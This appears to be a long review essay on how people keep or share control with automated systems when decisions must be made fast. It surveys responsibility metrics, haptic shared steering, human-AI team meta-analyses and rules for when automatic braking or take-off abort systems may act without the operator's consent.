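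Stix and colleagues (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, propose describing a loss of control by its severity and its persistence. This helps to separate a brief, minor loss from a lasting catastrophe. But persistence could mean either how long people are without control or whether they can undo what happened in the meantime. These can differ, because a loss of control can kill someone in one second or last a month without doing any damage. Severity depends on which goals people could no longer achieve. Neither measure covers whether anyone notices the loss, which Wiener thought essential. Noticing also matters for passive loss of control, since people who don't know that they have stopped overseeing something have no reason to start again.

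Together, these accounts suggest four questions to ask about any case:

- Which outcomes did people lose the power to determine?
- For how long?
- How far can they reverse the loss and its effects?
- Who knows that it happened?

### The four questions applied to one braking event

In the earlier example, a driver approaches a stationary car at 50 km/h. The system in the driver's car detects the stationary car 40 metres away, warns the driver 0.8 seconds before braking, and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared until the driver's car stops.

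The driver lost control over whether, when and how hard the car braked. The driver may have kept control of the steering, although hard braking leaves the tyres with less grip for turning. The driver still made all the higher-level decisions, including where to go next and whether to buy a car with this system again.

The braking lasts 2.8 seconds, but the driver may be without control for only part of that time. A driver who brakes within 0.8 seconds of the warning decides before the machine does. Zhang and colleagues found that urgent takeovers from automated driving take 2.25 seconds on average. A driver who takes that long responds 1.45 seconds after the brakes come on, when the car has already slowed to about 24 km/h. This driver can still override the system, but only for the rest of the braking.

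The driver regains full control, but whether anyone can reverse the effects depends on what else was on the road. The driver can drive on if the road behind was empty, but nobody can undo the injury to a motorcyclist who was following too closely, even though the driver lost control for less than three seconds.

The driver knows that the car braked but may not know what it detected, and the motorcyclist knows even less. If the car keeps no record of its sensor data, an investigator may never find out whether it braked for a real obstacle. With dynamic brake support, even the driver may not realise that the car did part of the braking.

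In other cases, a loss of control is easy to reverse and lasts for hours only because nobody knows about it. Suppose cyber-defence software disconnects a hospital computer from the network at midnight because its traffic looks suspicious. An analyst could reconnect it with a single command, but if nobody is on duty to notice the disconnection, the computer stays offline until morning.

### Measuring the person's share

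These questions help with a single event, but an engineer choosing between two designs has to compare results over thousands of events, which is easier with a number. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose one in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* to measure what they call causal responsibility, which is how much the person actually contributes to what the person and machine end up doing. This can differ greatly from role responsibility, the duties for which the person has to answer to others.

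The person's contribution can be measured by how well an observer who knew everything about the machine's side could predict the final action. If the observer could predict it perfectly, the person added nothing of their own. The more uncertainty remains, the more the person contributed.

They measure uncertainty with Shannon's entropy, *H*. For a variable *X* that takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*),

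*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and something certain to happen has an entropy of 0. The person's share of responsibility is then

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the action that person and machine finally carry out. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the readings the machine takes, *Y*ₐ is its analysis of them and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given", so the top of the fraction is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains for someone who knows all the machine's variables. Douer and Meyer assume no random noise within the system, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the person. The result lies between 0 and 1.

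In the simplest case, the machine only says yes or no, and the person's final choice decides the outcome. If *Y* is the machine's answer and *X* the person's choice, the formula becomes

Resp = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Suppose software recommends approving half of all cases and rejecting the other half, and a reviewer agrees with both kinds of recommendation equally often. The reviewer then also approves half of the cases, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. If the reviewer agrees 75 percent of the time, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the recommendation is

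−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits

and the reviewer's share is 0.81. The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

| How often the reviewer agrees with the software | Reviewer's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The score is a share of the uncertainty, so it can differ from the share of cases in which the reviewer overruled the software. A reviewer with a score of 0.81 overruled the software in only 25% of cases, and one with a score of 0.29 did so in 5%.

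Douer and Meyer applied the measure to an imaginary weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator has some independent information and can always overrule the machine. They expressed how well each could tell targets from non-targets as a detection sensitivity, *d*′, which is the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of object, in standard deviations. The operator's share fell below 0.2 when the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's, and was close to 0 when it was more than three times the operator's. The operator could still overrule the machine on every shot, but the best choice was nearly always to agree with it.

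They therefore think that simply requiring a human in the loop, often called "meaningful human control" in weapons policy, can be misleading. The figures are for an ideal operator, who is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the machine is, and they assume that the operator and designers want the same things. If the operator and designers weigh mistakes very differently, an ideal operator relies less on even an excellent machine. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, this difference raised the share from below 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

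### What the score can't tell apart

Douer and Meyer intend the measure as an additional tool for comparing designs and policies by estimating how much people will contribute on average. It doesn't measure how well they decide. A reviewer who ignores the software and tosses a coin scores 1, because the recommendation doesn't help predict the decision. An expert who ignores bad software and judges every case on its merits can get the same score. A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the software recommends scores 0, because the decision is perfectly predictable from the recommendation.

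Low scores are ambiguous too. Suppose that in the yes/no case above the reviewer never looks at the software's answer, and that both are right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. They will agree in 90.5 percent of cases, which gives the reviewer a share of 0.45, even though the reviewer made every decision alone. If both were always right, the share would be 0. This happens because Douer and Meyer set out to measure the person's unique contribution, and a contribution isn't unique if the machine would have produced the same result anyway. An auditor therefore can't tell from a low score whether the reviewer was careless or agreed with good software for good reasons.

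The model's most serious limitation for decisions under time pressure is that it ignores time. Douer and Meyer note that, leaving time aside, having the operator in the loop or on the loop can give exactly the same score, because the same information passes between operator and machine. But with half a second to act, whether the machine must wait for the operator's approval determines whether it acts at all.

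An average can also hide how often people had time to decide. Suppose a reviewer has no time to respond in four out of five cases, so the software's choice takes effect. In the remaining fifth of cases, the reviewer has enough time and disagrees with a quarter of the recommendations. The outcome then differs from the recommendation in 5 percent of all cases, for a score of 0.29. A reviewer who had enough time for every case and disagreed with 5 percent of the recommendations would get the same score. Scoring cases with and without enough time separately would show the difference, because the first reviewer would score 0.81 in the cases with enough time and 0 in the rest.

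The formula also counts only the operator's decisions as human. It treats the engineers' decision about when a car should brake as part of the machine. People who set careful limits in advance and then let the machine act would therefore score 0, however much influence those limits had.

### Judging a single event

Averages are little use to someone investigating one accident or one bad decision. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading by one employee. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, given how many warnings are wrong.

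They first set aside cases in which the machine alone determined what happened. In their example, a car brakes in an emergency without the driver's involvement, and they put the human contribution at zero. That is fair for the braking itself, but it leaves out the driver's earlier choices, such as how fast to drive and whether to look at a phone, which may have made the braking necessary.

When a person did make the final choice, they propose two measures. One concerns the information behind the choice. It compares three estimates of the situation: *p*, based only on the person's own information, *m*, based only on the machine's, and *c*, which combines both in the best possible way. If *D* is the distance between two estimates (they use a standard one called the Jensen-Shannon distance), the person's share of the information is

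*D*(*c*, *m*) / (*D*(*c*, *m*) + *D*(*c*, *p*))

The person's share falls as the combined estimate gets closer to the machine's. If the person and the machine would have reached the same estimate separately, the share is 0.5. This is more sensible than the average measure, which gives two perfect judges a score of 0.

The other measure concerns how reasonable the choice was, given everything the person knew at the time. If *U* is the expected value of an action, it equals

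e^(*U*(chosen action) − *U*(best action))

The best action scores 1, and worse ones score less. This largely deals with random dissent, because someone who tosses a coin will often choose an action with a clearly lower expected value and score badly. However, the score depends on the scale of *U*. An action 1 point worse than the best one scores 0.37, but if an investigator multiplies all the values by ten, the same action scores less than 0.0001. Investigators would have to agree beforehand on a scale and on how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to brake unnecessarily.

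### Measured and felt responsibility

People may also misjudge how much they contribute. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer compared the share of responsibility their model predicts for an ideal person with the share real people took and the share those people felt they had.

In the first of two experiments, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial they decided whether a rectangle came from a group of intact items, which were mostly short, or a group of defective items, which were mostly long. The groups overlapped, so even a careful inspector would make mistakes. A light showed a recommendation, red for defective and green for intact. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

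Half the students had rectangles that were hard to tell apart (*d*′ = 1) and half had easier ones (*d*′ = 2.3). Every student worked with a poor aid, which was right 69 percent of the time, and a good one, which was right 87 percent. They did 100 trials with each, the first 50 mainly for practice. Afterwards they rated their contribution from 1 to 7.

In the second experiment, 30 other students got the difficult rectangles and two good aids. One aid was the same as before. The other was just as good at telling defective items from intact ones but was set to be extremely cautious, so it caught nearly every defective item but also gave a red light for 65 percent of the intact ones.

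| Person and aid | Ideal share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult items, poor aid | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Difficult items, good aid | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Easier items, poor aid | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Easier items, good aid | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: difficult items, good aid | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: difficult items, overcautious aid | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

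The model predicted the general pattern well. People contributed less when the aid was better and more when their own information was better. The large exception, in both experiments, was students with difficult items and a good aid, who overestimated their own ability and overruled the aid far too often. Their combined sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so they would have done better if they had always followed it. Maximising the human share can therefore make decisions worse.

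Felt responsibility rose and fell with the measured share, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six group averages. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately, but this is true only in a relative sense. The students could tell which aid left more of the decision to them, but a rating of 2.5 out of 7 doesn't show whether someone feels more or less responsible than a measured share of 0.46 would justify. The correlation also rests on only six averages, two of which come from the same condition.

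In both experiments, people's opinion of the aid influenced their ratings more than their measured contribution did. Students rated the overcautious aid's ability to distinguish the items at only 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the other good aid, although both had the same detection sensitivity. People may therefore feel more in control of the outcome than they are when they distrust a machine, and less in control than they are when they admire it. The students also rated how responsible another person using the aid would be. Those ratings were also lower with the good aid, which suggests that people consider a machine's quality when they judge someone else.

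These conditions were close to ideal for the students to learn how much they contributed. Each rectangle appeared for 30 seconds, and the students found out after every trial whether they had been right. A driver whose car brakes by itself once in several years has a second or two to decide what to do, and may never learn what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. Felt and actual control could easily differ more in that situation, but these experiments did not test it. Douer and Meyer list the effects of limited decision time as something they still want to study.

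## The view that people and machines should keep deciding together

People who want to preserve joint decisions see separate decisions as a design failure. They think engineers create the problem by building a machine that does a whole task alone and hands it over to a person only when it can't continue. A person who works on the task with the machine throughout never has to take over suddenly.

In 1960, the same year as Wiener's warning, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) recounts that he wanted people and computers to cooperate in real time in making decisions and controlling complex situations. More recently, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that more automation need not mean less human control. Tong illustrates this with a digital camera, which measures light and steadies the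 image automatically while the photographer still controls the picture. This works partly because the camera and the photographer control different things, and it is harder when a person and a machine both control the same thing, such as which way a car turns.

### Sharing a steering wheel

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) contains the fullest defence of this view for driving. It presents a debate that the three Dutch researchers first held in front of their students, in which Abbink argues for shared control and de Winter for traded control.

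Abbink's argument applies as long as the driver is legally responsible and has to be ready to step in. Under traded control, drivers then have to watch a machine that is nearly always right and correct it at once when it is wrong. He blames fatal crashes of partly automated cars on this arrangement more than on the drivers. Airline pilots trade control with autopilots successfully, but they are trained professionals who work in pairs, follow strict procedures and usually have far more time than drivers.

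His remedy is haptic shared control, which works through touch. It can use the same sensors and the same planned path as traded control, but a motor applies the machine's steering as a turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel. The driver's hands apply a torque to the same wheel, which stays mechanically connected to the front wheels. In a simple version, the motor's torque is

*τ* = *k*(*θ*ₘ − *θ*)

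where *θ* is the wheel's actual angle, *θ*ₘ is the angle the machine would choose and *k* is a stiffness that engineers set. Suppose *k* is 0.1 newton metres per degree (an illustrative figure) and the machine would turn the wheel 10 degrees to the left. A driver who holds the wheel straight feels a pull of 1 newton metre to the left. If the driver yields, the wheel turns and the pull fades to nothing. A driver who wants to go 10 degrees to the right instead has to work against 2 newton metres. The driver can therefore feel how far the machine's choice is from their own, and can follow it or overpower it.

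The machine also gets information from the driver, whose resistance shows up as a lasting gap between *θ*ₘ and *θ*. Its software can then move the planned path towards the one the driver seems to prefer. Because each can respond to the other during the manoeuvre, they decide jointly, in many tiny rounds instead of one or two long ones. Abbink expects people to respond quickly because forces on the hands engage the fast reflexes they use in walking and cycling.

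Other kinds of shared control lack this exchange of forces. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, describe systems that mix the two inputs in software:

*u*ₛ = *λu*ₕ + (1 − *λ*)*u*ₘ

Here *u*ₕ is the driver's input, *u*ₘ is the machine's, *u*ₛ is what the car carries out and *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1. If *λ* is 0.5, equal turns in opposite directions cancel out, as in the earlier junction example, and the driver can't feel why through the wheel unless engineers add feedback. With haptic shared control there is only one wheel angle, and the car follows it.

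### How well sharing the wheel works

De Winter and colleagues describe simulator studies for and against shared control. In one by Mulder and colleagues, drivers with haptic guidance kept to their lane better than drivers steering without it, and better than the automation did when drivers let go of the wheel. In another, by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control recovered easily and stayed on the road, while those who had been trading control took over too late. The second study is more important because it tests the sudden takeover that sharing is supposed to prevent.

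De Winter thinks the everyday benefits are too small to justify the drawbacks. On a narrow road in one simulator study, haptic guidance reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but they also drove faster, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so they would have needed about 15 percent more road to stop. The experimenters could prevent this increase in speed by weakening the guidance above a certain speed. De Winter also cites research on learning in which physically guiding people's movements did not help them learn and sometimes hindered them, so drivers might lose skill with shared control too.

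The small gain in lane-keeping is not a strong objection, because haptic shared control is mainly meant to let drivers catch the machine's errors. De Winter's point about conflicts is more serious. If the car starts to overtake and the driver wants to stay in lane, the two push against each other. The driver can feel which way the machine is steering and how strongly, but not why. A driver who feels a pull to the left can't tell whether the sensors have detected a pedestrian or misread a road marking.

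*Human-machine Symbiosis* (Inga, Ruess and colleagues, 2021) describes the person and the machine as two controllers in one feedback loop, and notes that research usually assumes both have the same goal. If their goals are incompatible, their control actions conflict. Those goals come from a higher level of decision that models of shared control usually leave out. Haptic shared control is therefore much better suited to settling how sharply to turn than whether to turn left or right.

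Abbink also makes two large concessions. He thinks traded control is the best solution once a carmaker trusts its automation enough to accept responsibility while it is driving. He also does not propose sharing emergency braking, which acts at the last possible moment in situations a driver cannot handle. So even this advocate of shared control accepts separate decisions when time is shortest. His case is about the driving before an emergency, when there is still time to notice that the machine is going wrong.

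### Design rules for joint activity

In many jobs, people and machines share no physical control, such as a steering wheel, through which to sense each other's intentions, so they have to coordinate through screens, sounds and commands. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb for designing such systems, drawn from 120 articles and revised after 21 practitioners had tried them out.

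Four of the rules apply to fast decisions. One is that a machine should be no more assertive than necessary, because stronger interventions do more damage when they are wrong. Jalaeian and colleagues rank assertiveness from displaying information, through highlighting, recommending, interrupting and blocking the person's work, to taking control. Another is that people must be able to take full control. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software kept pushing the nose down while pilots fought to override it. Two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

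They also want people to be able to increase or reduce their own involvement "at the required tempo". This turns the timing condition into a design requirement that people have enough time to monitor the machine and intervene. Engineers often can't meet it when only a second or two is available.

The fourth rule, to make the machine predictable, helps even when there is no time for an exchange. A driver who knows that the car will brake hard in a straight line, and will release the brakes if the driver swerves, can choose a manoeuvre that fits the car's response. Driver and car still decide separately, but their decisions are less likely to clash. Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that their rules still need testing in practice. Practitioners' feedback helped make the rules clearer and more usable, but it can't show that systems that follow them produce better decisions.

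### Leaving the final choice to a person

Another way to keep people involved is to divide a task so that the machine prepares and the person makes the final choice. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested this with 12 pilots in a flight simulator, who had to follow a flight path, respond to warning lights and gauges, and deal with targets on the ground. With full automation, the computer found each target, identified it and fired. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot fired.

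Pilots who kept the decision to fire responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average, compared with 3.81 seconds under full automation, but they followed the flight path less accurately. Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control over releasing weapons, though he admits that it is hard to weigh faster responses against less accurate flying.

Hancock's experiment only modestly supports joint decisions under time pressure. Targets appeared about once a minute, so the pilots were seldom rushed. He also couldn't compare the quality of the firing decisions, because under full automation the computer made all of them. And a person who formally makes the final choice may contribute very little to it, as the responsibility measure showed for an operator working with a much more accurate machine.

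### Advice when time is short

Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested how people judge a machine's advice when they have to do so quickly. In two laboratory experiments, participants looked for dangerous items in X-ray images of luggage. They worked without help, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one, and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before they inspected the image. In the second, it gave its advice afterwards, before they made their final decision.

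When the advice came first, participants did worse with 4.5 seconds than with 9, whether or not they had an aid. When it came after they had inspected the image themselves, only those without an aid did worse with the shorter time. This supports Woods's idea of using a machine's output as evidence in one's own reasoning, since people who have already looked at the image have something to compare the advice with. However, this order requires time for an extra step, because people have to reach a judgement, take in the advice and then decide.

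In both experiments, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. Changing the order protected people from the effects of haste, but it did not make the human check worthwhile for accuracy.

Some earlier research found that time pressure could help people make better use of a reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises 2009 work by Rice and Keller, in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and were less accurate than the aid. Under time pressure, they followed it more often and did as well as the aid or better. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found that people searching for targets in a simulated drone mission depended more on an aid when hurried, which improved results if the aid was highly reliable. Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in either of their experiments.

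Even if the favourable findings held generally, they would do little to support the case for joint decisions. The hurried participants did better mainly because they relied less on their own judgement. If the best thing a person can do under time pressure is accept the machine's answer, asking them to approve it adds delay, and their approval is only nominal.

### Sharing the job of stopping

A 2025 experiment casts doubt on the idea that keeping people involved in a task keeps them ready to act, at least in one common arrangement where a person and a machine are both supposed to stop an action. Psychologists call the ability to cancel an action that has become inappropriate "response inhibition". They usually study it by having people respond quickly to a signal and occasionally giving a second signal that means "stop".

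Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025), in *Shared control impairs cognitive control*, gave participants an AI that often, but not always, did the stopping for them, as a partly automated car might. When the AI did not intervene, participants were significantly slower to stop than when they had sole responsibility. The preprint *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition* reports the impairment in 40 people in the same kind of experiment. The effect may not be limited to machines. Siri, Abubshait and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of humanoid robot's presence on human's cognitive control*, note earlier findings that a human partner's presence also makes people worse at stopping.

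A small delay matters when there is little time to act. At 50 km/h, a car travels another 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second that the driver takes to react. Still, these were laboratory tasks with a small sample, and the size of the effect in a real car is unknown.

The result also applies more directly to emergency braking than to haptic shared control, even though the researchers describe their arrangement as sharing control. Their participants had a backup that either stopped the action or did nothing, whereas a driver with haptic guidance feels the machine's force all the time and might notice it fade. The experiment by Flemisch and colleagues suggests that feeling this force helps when steering guidance fails, but it may not help a driver who has come to rely on automatic braking.

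### Results across many tasks

The broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together comes from two analyses that pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered more than 100 studies, mostly of AI that classified or predicted things instead of generating text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled studies of generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Both report Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

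| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | More than 100 studies, 370 effect sizes | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the older studies, the losses occurred in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed significantly greater gains. The combination also outperformed both partners when the person was the better one, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for joint decisions under time pressure, where, as Bainbridge pointed out, the machine is often better.

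The −0.35 figure is less reliable than the size of the 2026 analysis suggests. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Neither analysis focused on decisions with short time limits.

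Someone who favours joint decisions can also object to the comparison with "the better of the two", because researchers identify the better partner after the experiment, whereas a designer may not know beforehand which it will be, or the answer may change from case to case. An average is also a poor measure of rare failures. A driver who makes the car's steering slightly worse every day might still save a life on the one day when its sensors miss a lorry. This is essentially Abbink's argument, and it is a good reason not to remove people just because the average score would improve. But it needs evidence that people catch the rare failures, and the results from the steering simulator and the stopping experiment conflict on this point.

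More encouragingly, the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of person and AI did better when they had some division of labour, for instance by handling different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI that explained its output. The researchers treat both findings as hypotheses, because the studies differed in many other ways. Explanations take time to read, so they are of limited use in a decision that lasts two seconds. Dividing a task needs much less conversation, but it works by leaving fewer things for person and machine to decide together.

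### Pooling judgements by confidence

Two people can combine their judgements within a short time budget by each deciding alone and stating how confident they are. If they disagree, a rule picks the more confident answer. This method can do better than either person alone.

Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, tested this with 100 people who steered simulated robots by remote control. Each participant drove two robots for 6 seconds each, chose the one that responded with less delay and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers excluded 20 participants for reasons such as poor accuracy, paired the other 80 in every possible way and looked at trials in which the two people had chosen different robots. The more confident answer was right significantly more often than the answer of the better-performing member of the pair. The less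 confident answer was right less often than a random pick between the two.

But each pair consisted of two people, not a person and a machine. They decided separately, without interacting, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. The 3,160 pairs also came from the same 80 people, each of whom appeared in 79 pairs, so the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the result is.

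The method could still be useful for people and machines, because applying the rule takes almost no time. The gain was larger when the two people were about equally skilled, and it depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Both conditions may be hard for a person and a machine to meet. A fast machine may be far better than its operator at some cases and far worse at others, and if it is very confident when it is wrong, the rule will choose the machine's answer when it should choose the operator's. Someone would have to test the method on such pairs before relying on it.

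### When a short time budget still allows a joint decision

In the earlier braking example, with the same illustrative times for detection and action, the driver would have 0.9 seconds to respond, less than half the average response time in urgent takeovers. A joint decision in that time is therefore realistic only for someone who is already paying attention and has a simple, practised response to give.

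Deciding together also requires a channel that the person and the machine are both already using. A force on a steering wheel meets this condition because the driver doesn't have to look at a display or interpret a message. A written recommendation doesn't meet it, and neither did the radio at Überlingen, although there was more time. The question also has to be simple enough to settle through the channel. A driver and a machine can settle a few degrees of steering through the wheel, but if they disagree about the destination or about whether an obstacle exists, they need to exchange reasons.

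The person must also be able to improve the decision. Evidence on advice and on human-AI combinations suggests that a person who is much less accurate than the machine will usually make the result worse, unless they can recognise the cases in which the machine fails. If there is time, the person should make their own judgement before seeing the machine's advice.

Finally, engineers have to decide beforehand what happens if neither side gives way. With haptic shared control, they do this largely by choosing the stiffness *k*, or a rule for changing it, before they know what the driver will face. A wheel stiff enough to stop a driver from steering into a car they haven't seen could also stop them from steering round a pedestrian the sensors have missed.

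## The view that people should set limits in advance and let the machine act

Engineers who choose the stiffness of a shared steering wheel decide long beforehand how hard a driver must push to override the machine. Some people would apply this approach to the whole decision and set in advance what a machine may do without human approval.

They point out that people can exercise control before an event as well as during it. Engineers and regulators can spend years studying accident records and testing prototypes to decide when a car should brake by itself, while a driver has about a second. If people have already decided that the car should brake for a stationary vehicle, asking the driver again mostly adds delay. By Chin and colleagues' definition of control, people can control an outcome through a rule that a machine follows reliably.

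### Making a decision and carrying it out

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as safety, privacy or physical integrity. They think that people should make all such decisions, but that a machine may carry out a decision people have already made. A guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits a ship, because people made that decision when they launched it.

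Other weapons are harder to place. People can program a naval mine to explode when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, without knowing which ship will come or when. They can also program an unmanned vessel to attack anything it classifies as a threat, which leaves much more of the decision to the machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues see a spectrum with no clear boundary, so experts have to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders. An emergency brake is probably closest to the mine, since its engineers decided what kind of obstacle it should brake for but not which one.

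They call control before a moral problem arises prior control, and control during the problem real-time control. Prior control leaves time to deliberate, but the earlier people decide, the less they know about the circumstances. With real-time control, people know more about the circumstances but have less time to deliberate. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand while still allowing people to make late adjustments. For example, before a surveillance flight, a person can forbid a drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone then needs no further instruction on that point.

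Limits can also cover where a machine may act. Goalkeeper, a gun that defends ships against missiles, can fire by itself, but navies use this mode only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles. Targets are easy to identify there, and falling debris does less harm. If a machine's use is not morally acceptable under any circumstances, this approach amounts to banning it.

The distinction works less well when the earlier instruction was a mistake. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya. The pilot had accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He then decided to land but did not cancel the instruction correctly. When he pushed the aircraft down, the autopilot treated his force as a disturbance and pushed harder the other way. It was following an instruction the pilot had never meant to give. Prior control therefore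 needs a reliable way to withdraw instructions as well as give them.

### Letting the machine take control without consent

People can also decide in advance that a machine may take control from them. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability to argue that safety sometimes requires this. They consider a car whose computer detects that the car in front is braking sharply and that its own driver has not reacted. The computer can either warn the driver or brake by itself.

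Let *d* be the chance that the computer recognises a real danger, *m* the chance that it correctly notices the driver isn't braking, and *r* the chance that the driver responds properly to a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's two kinds of error are independent and that the automatic brakes work. The chance of preventing an accident is

*d* × *m* × *r* with a warning, and

*d* × *m* with automatic braking.

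If *d* is 0.95, *m* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.7 (illustrative figures), a warning prevents 66 percent of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 percent. Automatic braking cannot do worse than a warning on this measure, because *r* is at most 1.

That result is true almost by definition, so the comparison depends largely on what happens when there is no danger. If *f* is the chance that the computer sees a danger that isn't there, and the driver isn't braking, the computer responds wrongly with probability *f* × *m* in either design. A false warning is mainly annoying, but false braking may cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this difference but do not weigh the added harm from false braking against the accidents prevented.

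They also point out that the computer could make fewer false detections by waiting for more information. It can't delay a warning for long, because the driver needs time to respond. Zhang and colleagues found that urgent takeovers took 2.25 seconds on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels 31 metres in that time. A car that brakes by itself can spend that time checking again. Acting without consent can therefore make a machine more accurate as well as faster, if engineers use the extra time for checking.

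Inagaki and Sheridan then consider a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car behind. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder, or briefly ignore the driver's steering. Ignoring the steering prevents the most accidents, for the same reason as before. But if the computer is wrong, it stops the driver from making a safe lane change.

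In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a computer that blocked their lane changes, even though blocking prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but not let it stop them from doing what they want. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers might be less tolerant of a real one. A possible compromise is to stiffen the steering wheel but let drivers overpower it, though this loses some of the safety advantage of blocking.

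### The aborted take-off

Machines may need authority for only part of a task. Inagaki summarises their own earlier work on engine failure while an aircraft is accelerating for take-off. The pilot must either stop on the runway or take off and make an emergency landing. Pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and continue if it has reached that speed. They work out V1 for each take-off from factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway.

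The rule is simple but hard to apply, because the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alarm, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop and begin slowing the aircraft. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and the alarm may be false. In an example on the pilots' website Code7700 (2019), a pilot who begins to stop two seconds after V1 needs another 500 feet and runs off the runway.

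Inagaki modelled the expected loss from wrong and late decisions after an engine alarm. He concluded that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

An alternative is to leave the pilot in charge throughout but have the cockpit display show "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". An "Engine failure" message leaves the pilot to work out whether to stop (before V1) or continue (after it), and people sometimes get this wrong. But in experiments that Inagaki ran with Takae and Moray, a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between pilot and computer did. This is good evidence against always leaving the final decision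 to a person, although exactly when authority should shift depends on how reliable the alarm and the pilot are.

### Comparing delay with false alarms

A much simpler calculation shows why authority might shift. It is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose an alarm has gone off. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is right and *q* the chance that a person acts too late. The machine should act by itself if

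*p* × *q* × cost of inaction > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false action

The left side is the expected loss from waiting for the person, and the right side is the expected loss from acting at once. Suppose failing to act in a real danger causes a loss of 100, and acting when there is no danger causes a loss of 20.

| | Reliable alarm, little time | Doubtful alarm, plenty of time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the alarm is right, *p* | 0.9 | 0.3 |
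| Chance the person is too late, *q* | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 36 | 1.5 |
| Expected cost of acting | 2 | 14 |
| Better choice | Act | Wait |

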